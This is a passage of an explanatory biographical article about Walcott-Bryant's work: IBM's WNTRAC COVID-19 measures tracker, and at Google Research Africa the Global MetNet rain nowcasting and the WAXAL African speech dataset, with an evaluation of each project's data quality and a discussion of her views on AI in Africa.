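In 2020 IBM also built the Worldwide Non-pharmaceutical Interventions Tracker for COVID-19 (WNTRAC), a dataset of measures such as school closures, lockdowns and mask rules. The first paper on it, *WNTRAC* (2020), reported over 6,000 measures. Other projects had volunteers search news and government announcements, but IBM's researchers started from Wikipedia, where editors were already summarizing the measures country by country, often in a single sentence.

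Suryanarayanan, Tsou and colleagues (2021) explain the procedure in *AI-assisted tracking of worldwide non-pharmaceutical interventions for COVID-19*. Every day, software downloaded 261 Wikipedia articles and split them into sentences. A group of classifiers trained on 1,490 hand-labeled sentences sorted each sentence into one of 16 types of measure or discarded it. Other programs extracted the date, the place and details such as the maximum size of a gathering. When a sentence left out the date or place, the software looked for it in nearby sentences or headings.

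The software then compared the results with the previous download and showed volunteers only what was new. They saw each proposed entry beside the original article and could correct, save or discard it. This review took about two person-hours a day. The paper gives the coverage as 261 "countries and territories," but that figure includes 54 US states and territories.

To check quality, two experts independently labeled a random 2% of the entries that volunteers had reviewed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. The table gives separate kappa values for the volunteers' agreement with each of two expert groups.

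| Part of the entry | Volunteers and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 0.99 and 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Type of measure | 0.63 and 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Date | 0.50 and 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Imposed or lifted | 0.36 and 0.43 | 0.74 |
| All parts together | 0.26 and 0.29 | 0.61 |

The dataset is therefore good for finding where a government acted and fairly good for finding what kind of measure it took. For the five most common types of measure, volunteers' agreement with the experts on the type rose to 0.77–0.81. The dataset is much weaker for analyses that need every detail of an entry to be right. Even the experts often disagreed on complete entries, so some of the difficulty lies in the sentences themselves.

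Kappa also doesn't account for measures that never entered the dataset. After the first round of checks, reviewers saw only sentences that the software had selected, so they could not catch the ones it missed. Measures that governments lifted seem especially likely to be missing. The dataset recorded over 3,000 new measures in March 2020 but fewer than 500 lifted between April and September. Suryanarayanan and colleagues warned users about this imbalance, which matters when estimating how long a measure lasted.

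They also proposed an index that combined the strictness of the rules with how well people followed them, as measured by phone mobility data. If the rules should have cut movement by 50% but it fell by only 5%, the compliance score is 0.06 out of 1. The score is a rough proxy, because people may also stay home out of fear of infection.

Walcott-Bryant was listed 24th among the paper's 26 authors, who came from IBM laboratories in the United States, Kenya and Israel. It is hard to tell from her place in the list what she contributed, but she managed a team in Nairobi at the time, and her AMLD biography cites the tracker as an example of her work.

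Other researchers used the data. *A causal inference approach for estimating effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions during Covid-19* drew on WNTRAC for 113 countries, and by then the dataset had grown to over 8,000 measures. The study kept only five common, well-defined types of measure, which was sensible because reviewers agreed much better on the common types. IBM updated the dataset until October 2021.

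## Leading Google Research Africa, and her views on AI in Africa

Much of the work that Walcott-Bryant now presents in public for Google began before she arrived, or came from Google teams on other continents.

### The Accra and Nairobi teams

According to Google's *How AI is helping African communities and businesses*, Jeff Dean, a senior vice president at the company, championed the Accra research center, which Google announced in 2018, and Yossi Matias came to oversee research in Africa. Moustapha Cisse, a Senegalese computer scientist, was the center's early research lead and chose the name WAXAL in 2020, according to TechCabal's *How Google wants to teach AI Africa's 2,000 languages* (2026). The WAXAL paper lists him without an affiliation, so he seems to have left Google since.

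The Nairobi team is younger, and there is no sign that anyone led it before Walcott-Bryant. It is less clear who, if anyone, ran the Accra team between Cisse and her. Abdoulaye Diack, a program manager at Google Research, said in Techpoint Africa's *Google is expanding WAXAL beyond 21 languages* that the group's residency program had ended. Google now hires student researchers from across the continent, so the headcount on the group's web page, which includes residents, may be out of date.

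Her own research interest at Google is food security. According to her Deep Learning Indaba biography, she works on making Africa's food systems more resilient with AI. Google Research lists two such projects for the team, one on forecasting food insecurity and one on improving networks of smallholder farmers. In 2025 she gave a keynote at the science week of CGIAR, an international agricultural research partnership. Her examples included flood forecasting, finding field boundaries and very local weather forecasts, according to CGIAR's *AI Powered innovation report* (2025).

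This interest seems to have produced little published research under her name so far. The clearest paper from her Google years is the original WAXAL paper, which is about speech. She is listed fifth from last of its 43 authors, among Google's senior staff.

### Rain forecasts without radar

In March 2025 Google began showing rain forecasts for the next 12 hours to people across Africa who search for the weather. Meteorologists call forecasting a few hours ahead at fine resolution "nowcasting". Google had already worked on nowcasting elsewhere, producing three versions of its MetNet model between 2020 and 2023 (9to5Google, 2023). According to Google Research's *MetNet-3*, the third version covered the contiguous United States and parts of Europe.

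Those places have dense networks of weather radar. Africa has 37 radar facilities and North America has 291, according to Brempong and Agrawal (2025) in *Nowcasting on Search is bringing AI-powered weather forecasts to people across Africa*. Africa is also about a fifth larger than North America, so it has roughly a tenth as many facilities per square kilometre.

Physics-based forecasts don't fill the gap. The leading global model, Europe's HRES, starts a new run every six hours and takes about six hours to deliver the results. By then its one-hour forecast is out of date, so anyone who wants to know about the next hour must use a forecast made at least seven hours ahead. Tropical storms can form and die out in under 30 minutes.

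*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the newer Global MetNet works around the shortage of radar. The main idea is to separate the training data from the data used to make forecasts. Training data can be months old, so the team could use accurate measurements that arrive late or rarely. The main source is a NASA satellite that carries its own rain radar and a microwave sensor. It scans a strip about 250 km wide and returns to a given place only about every two and a half days. That is too infrequent to follow a storm, but more than four years of these measurements add up to a useful training set. The model also learned from ground radar in the United States, Europe and Japan, and from a denser but less accurate satellite estimate of rainfall.

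A live forecast then works as follows:

1. Software blends images from seven geostationary satellites, each of which stays above one part of the Earth, into a global picture every half hour. The picture is about an hour old when it is ready, and the model takes the last three.
2. The model adds the latest available HRES data, which are 6 to 12 hours old, along with elevation and location.
3. A neural network divides the world into cells about 5 km across. For each cell and each 15-minute step, it estimates the probability of different rates of rainfall.
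4. Software compares these probabilities with thresholds to decide what to show. If the threshold for light rain two hours ahead were 35% and the model gave 40%, the forecast would show rain.

The whole calculation takes under a minute. In their July 2025 post, Walcott-Bryant and Matias credit "satellite data and ground observations" for the forecasts. Ground radar helps the African forecasts only indirectly, because the model learned from radar on other continents. Agrawal and colleagues trained a version that received live radar data, and it did better only in regions that supplied that data.

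They measured accuracy mainly with the critical success index (CSI):

CSI = hits ÷ (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose rain falls in 100 cells, and the model predicts rain in 60 of them and in 40 others that stay dry. The score is 60 divided by the 140 cells where rain fell or was predicted, or about 0.43. Correct forecasts of dry weather don't count, because otherwise a model could score well in a desert by never predicting rain.

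The test covered June 2023 to May 2024, a period outside the training data. Global MetNet beat HRES in Africa at every rainfall rate and at all lead times up to 12 hours. Worldwide, its score for drizzle was about 0.18 higher in the first hour. The comparison counts HRES's six-hour delay against it, which is fair to users but makes the result weak evidence of which model represents the weather better. The team therefore built a tougher baseline by training the same kind of network on HRES data alone. Global MetNet beat that too, though its lead shrank toward the twelfth hour.

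The new model still relies on the old one. Without HRES data, its score for light rain fell by about 0.08, mostly in forecasts more than six hours ahead. Without the geostationary images, its score for rain falling at that moment dropped by 0.03 to 0.05.

The evidence is weaker for Africa than for places with radar. In Africa, Agrawal and colleagues scored the forecasts against the same NASA satellite product the model had learned to predict, so any systematic error in that product would go unnoticed. They also checked the model against ground radar in the United States, Europe and Japan, where it again beat the physics-based forecasts, but those radar networks had supplied some of its training data. A comparison with African rain gauges would be much more convincing. Brempong and Agrawal wrote that Google was working with local scientists to evaluate the forecasts further.

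Agrawal and colleagues also report that the model makes forecasts in the global South about as good as those from HRES, an older model, in the global North. This is a large improvement, but Global MetNet also improves forecasts in the North, so the comparison doesn't show that the gap between the regions has closed.

Global MetNet's main known fault is that it predicts heavy rain too often. The team defends this on safety grounds, which is reasonable for flood warnings. When a storm hit West Africa on April 24, 2024, HRES missed the rain almost entirely, while Global MetNet placed it well. But false alarms can also hurt farmers, who may put off spreading fertilizer because of rain that never comes. The team found that different thresholds could reduce the bias with little loss of CSI, so the bias is partly a choice about whom the forecast should serve.

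Emmanuel Asiedu Brempong, a research engineer at Google Research Africa, is an author of the paper, but Walcott-Bryant is not. She and Matias wrote that the Accra and Nairobi teams "helped to make" the forecasts available, which seems about right because the model has a long history elsewhere in Google.

### WAXAL

WAXAL, named after the Wolof word for "speak," is a more African project, but it also began before she joined Google. Diack, Nelson and colleagues (*WAXAL*, 2026) report that the original collection ran from January 2021 to March 2024, and she was at IBM for more than the first year of that period.

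The project collected two kinds of recordings. For speech recognition, people looked at pictures covering at least 50 topics and described them in their own language, usually wherever they were. Describing a picture produces more natural speech than reading a script, including the switching between languages that is common in African cities. Paid local experts transcribed part of the audio, with only one person per recording, so there is no measure of how often experts would have disagreed.

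To create synthetic voices, the project needed clean recordings of a single speaker. Siyavora and Diack (2026) explained in *WAXAL*, a Google Research post, that community members worked in pairs to write scripts and took turns reading and recording, and that some used project money to build their own studio boxes.

African institutions collected the data, with money and guidance from Google. Makerere University in Uganda handled nine languages, and the University of Ghana handled eight. Digital Umuganda, a Rwandan organization, worked with Addis Ababa University on recordings for speech recognition. Media Trust, Loud and Clear, and the Senegalese center of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences recorded voices in studios.

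The reported sizes differ because they count different things at different times:

| Version | Languages | Transcribed speech | All speech collected for recognition | Studio recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch, February 2026 | 21 | 1,250 hours | Over 11,000 hours | Over 20 hours |
| Update, March 2026 | 27 | 1,846 hours | Not given | Over 565 hours |
| Revised paper, 2026 | 27 | 2,340 hours | Over 14,100 hours | 247 hours |

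The launch figures come from Google's *Introducing WAXAL*. The 1,250 hours are the transcribed part of the 11,000, or about a tenth of the audio. Developers normally need audio paired with text to train a speech recognizer. The number of languages did grow, from 21 to 27. Of the 27, 19 have data for speech recognition and 15 for synthetic voices, so seven have both.

The studio figures are harder to reconcile. The first version of the paper gives about 186 hours, while the launch post gives 20. The total also fell later, from 565 hours to 247. The team doesn't explain these differences, but it may have removed poor recordings or changed how it counted.

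The institutions own the data they collected, but they released it under a Creative Commons license, CC-BY-4.0, which lets anyone copy it, change it and sell products based on it as long as they give credit. So the institutions can't charge Google or anyone else for using the released recordings, or withdraw permission from a user who follows the terms. The people recorded gave informed consent for their recordings to be released for research under a permissive license. Diack and colleagues acknowledge that others could use the studio voices in unforeseen ways, but argue that the benefits outweigh this risk.

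The best independent test of the WAXAL data is *WaxalNet* (2026), by Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University Africa. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. The best existing model that covered all 19 languages averaged 52.3%. The best model trained on WAXAL averaged 31.5%.

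This is a big gain, but it still leaves errors in nearly one word out of three on average, and the rate varies widely between languages. It was 11.2% for Luganda and 69.2% for Ikposo, which is spoken in Togo and Ghana. For Lingala, an existing model did slightly better without WAXAL than any model trained on it. Training on WAXAL also made one model worse at transcribing a set of recordings of people reading aloud, with errors rising from 36.7% to 42.0%. Diack and colleagues saw a similar loss in a model that had already been trained on recordings from that set, while two other models got better at transcribing them.

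Both teams had to repair the data. Olufemi and colleagues removed about 2% of the recordings, mostly because the transcript was cut off or did not match the audio. In Google's first release, the same speakers appeared in both the training and test data for 13 languages, which can make a model look better than it is. The revised version keeps the speakers separate.

Counting word errors can overstate the problem, since a misspelled word may still be clear. Diack and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate how well another model's transcripts preserved the meaning, and the average rating was 0.74 out of 1. Native speakers' ratings correlated fairly well with Gemini's (0.71), but the speakers checked only 99 transcripts in two languages.

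Researchers have already used the project's data. Siyavora and Diack cite a 5,000-hour collection in five Ghanaian languages and the first open dataset of Akan speakers with conditions such as cerebral palsy and stammering. According to TechCabal, the Ghanaian recordings also led to a maternal health chatbot in local languages.

### The other programs in her July 2025 post

Walcott-Bryant and Matias described four programs besides nowcasting. In Ghana, Google tested its LearnLM education model on assessing students' answers, first with 3,500 high school students in seven schools and then with 5,000 in 13 schools. Walcott-Bryant and Matias did not report whether the students learned more.

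Google Research's global river model forecasts floods up to seven days ahead in 41 African countries, in areas where 460 million people live, though far fewer people may have received a warning. The model estimates conditions at "virtual gauges" where rivers have no physical ones.

A third program maps how easily women can reach emergency obstetric care. Google launched it in Nigeria in 2023 and in Ghana in 2025 with the OnTIME Consortium. The fourth, Open Buildings, is the one most clearly from the African group. It outlines 1.8 billion structures from satellite images, and Rwanda's health ministry has used it to decide where to put health facilities. Google first released it in 2021, before Walcott-Bryant joined.

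The post also mentions $37 million in funding for AI in Africa. This cumulative figure includes money Google had already committed but not announced, according to Google's *Supporting the future of AI Research in Africa and globally*. The largest part was $25 million for food security projects. Another $7 million went to AI education and safety programs, $3 million to the African language network Masakhane, and $1 million to each of two South African research institutes. These add up to $37 million, so the new AI Community Center in Accra and the startup fund, which were announced at the same time, appear to be in addition to it. The sum is not her research budget, and all of it except the $2 million for the South African institutes came from Google.org, the company's philanthropic arm.

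### Her views on AI in Africa

Walcott-Bryant has said little in public about AI policy, and most of that is in abstracts and launch statements. Her fullest early statement is the abstract of her ICLR 2020 keynote, where she wrote of AI that people had been "captivated by its promise while wary of its possible misuse." As examples, she cited AI that was helping radiologists and photorealistic fake video, which she said distorts "our concept of what is real." She concluded that "we must thoughtfully harness AI" for scientific and social problems.

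The abstract does not explain what thoughtful use requires. It mentions governance and policy as areas where AI could open opportunities, but does not propose rules for AI itself. Her work at IBM gives a better idea of her approach in practice, since the digital health wallet let patients decide who saw their records. She has made no known public statement on catastrophic AI risk.

By 2026 her emphasis had moved from using AI carefully to who gets to build it. At the launch of WAXAL, which Google funded, she predicted that the dataset would let students, researchers and entrepreneurs build technology "on their own terms, in their own languages," as quoted in Nairametrics' *Google launches WAXAL AI speech project in 21 African languages* (2026). She called the empowerment of people in Africa its "ultimate impact." The Citizen's *Say what?* carried the same statement.

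One objection is that Africans can hardly build on their own terms if foreign companies supply the foundations. Vota (2026), in *Borrow the Ceiling While Building Africa's Artificial Intelligence Floor*, argues that AI "made in Africa" should run on a worker's own handset, where "a directive in Washington" could not turn it off. *The Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2025), a review of AI and satellite crop mapping for African farmers, raises a similar concern in Walcott-Bryant's own field, pointing to unequal access to such technologies and Chinese and US control of them.

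TechCabal asked Google whether WAXAL could leave local developers dependent on the company's products. Diack replied that the data belong to the partners and that "what is most important is that we are not left behind." Developers can build on WAXAL without paying for Google's services and can combine it with open models that they download and adapt themselves.

This is a good answer for the data. A startup in Kampala that has downloaded WAXAL can keep using it even if Google loses interest. It also has other sources, such as African Next Voices, a Gates Foundation project with 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages. But the answer doesn't address computing power or the money for the next round of collection, which still comes largely from abroad. The most accurate model that Olufemi and colleagues trained needs 10.5 GB of memory and runs four to five times slower than real time on a single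 processor thread, which rules out most phones. The smallest model they tested would fit easily, but its average error rate was 44.8%.

Nowcasting fits her phrase much less well. People in Africa get the forecasts through Google Search, and if Google withdrew them, users could not run the model themselves. Agrawal and colleagues list better access to the technology for weather agencies in developing countries as future work. Until that happens, Vota's objection applies almost fully to the forecasts.
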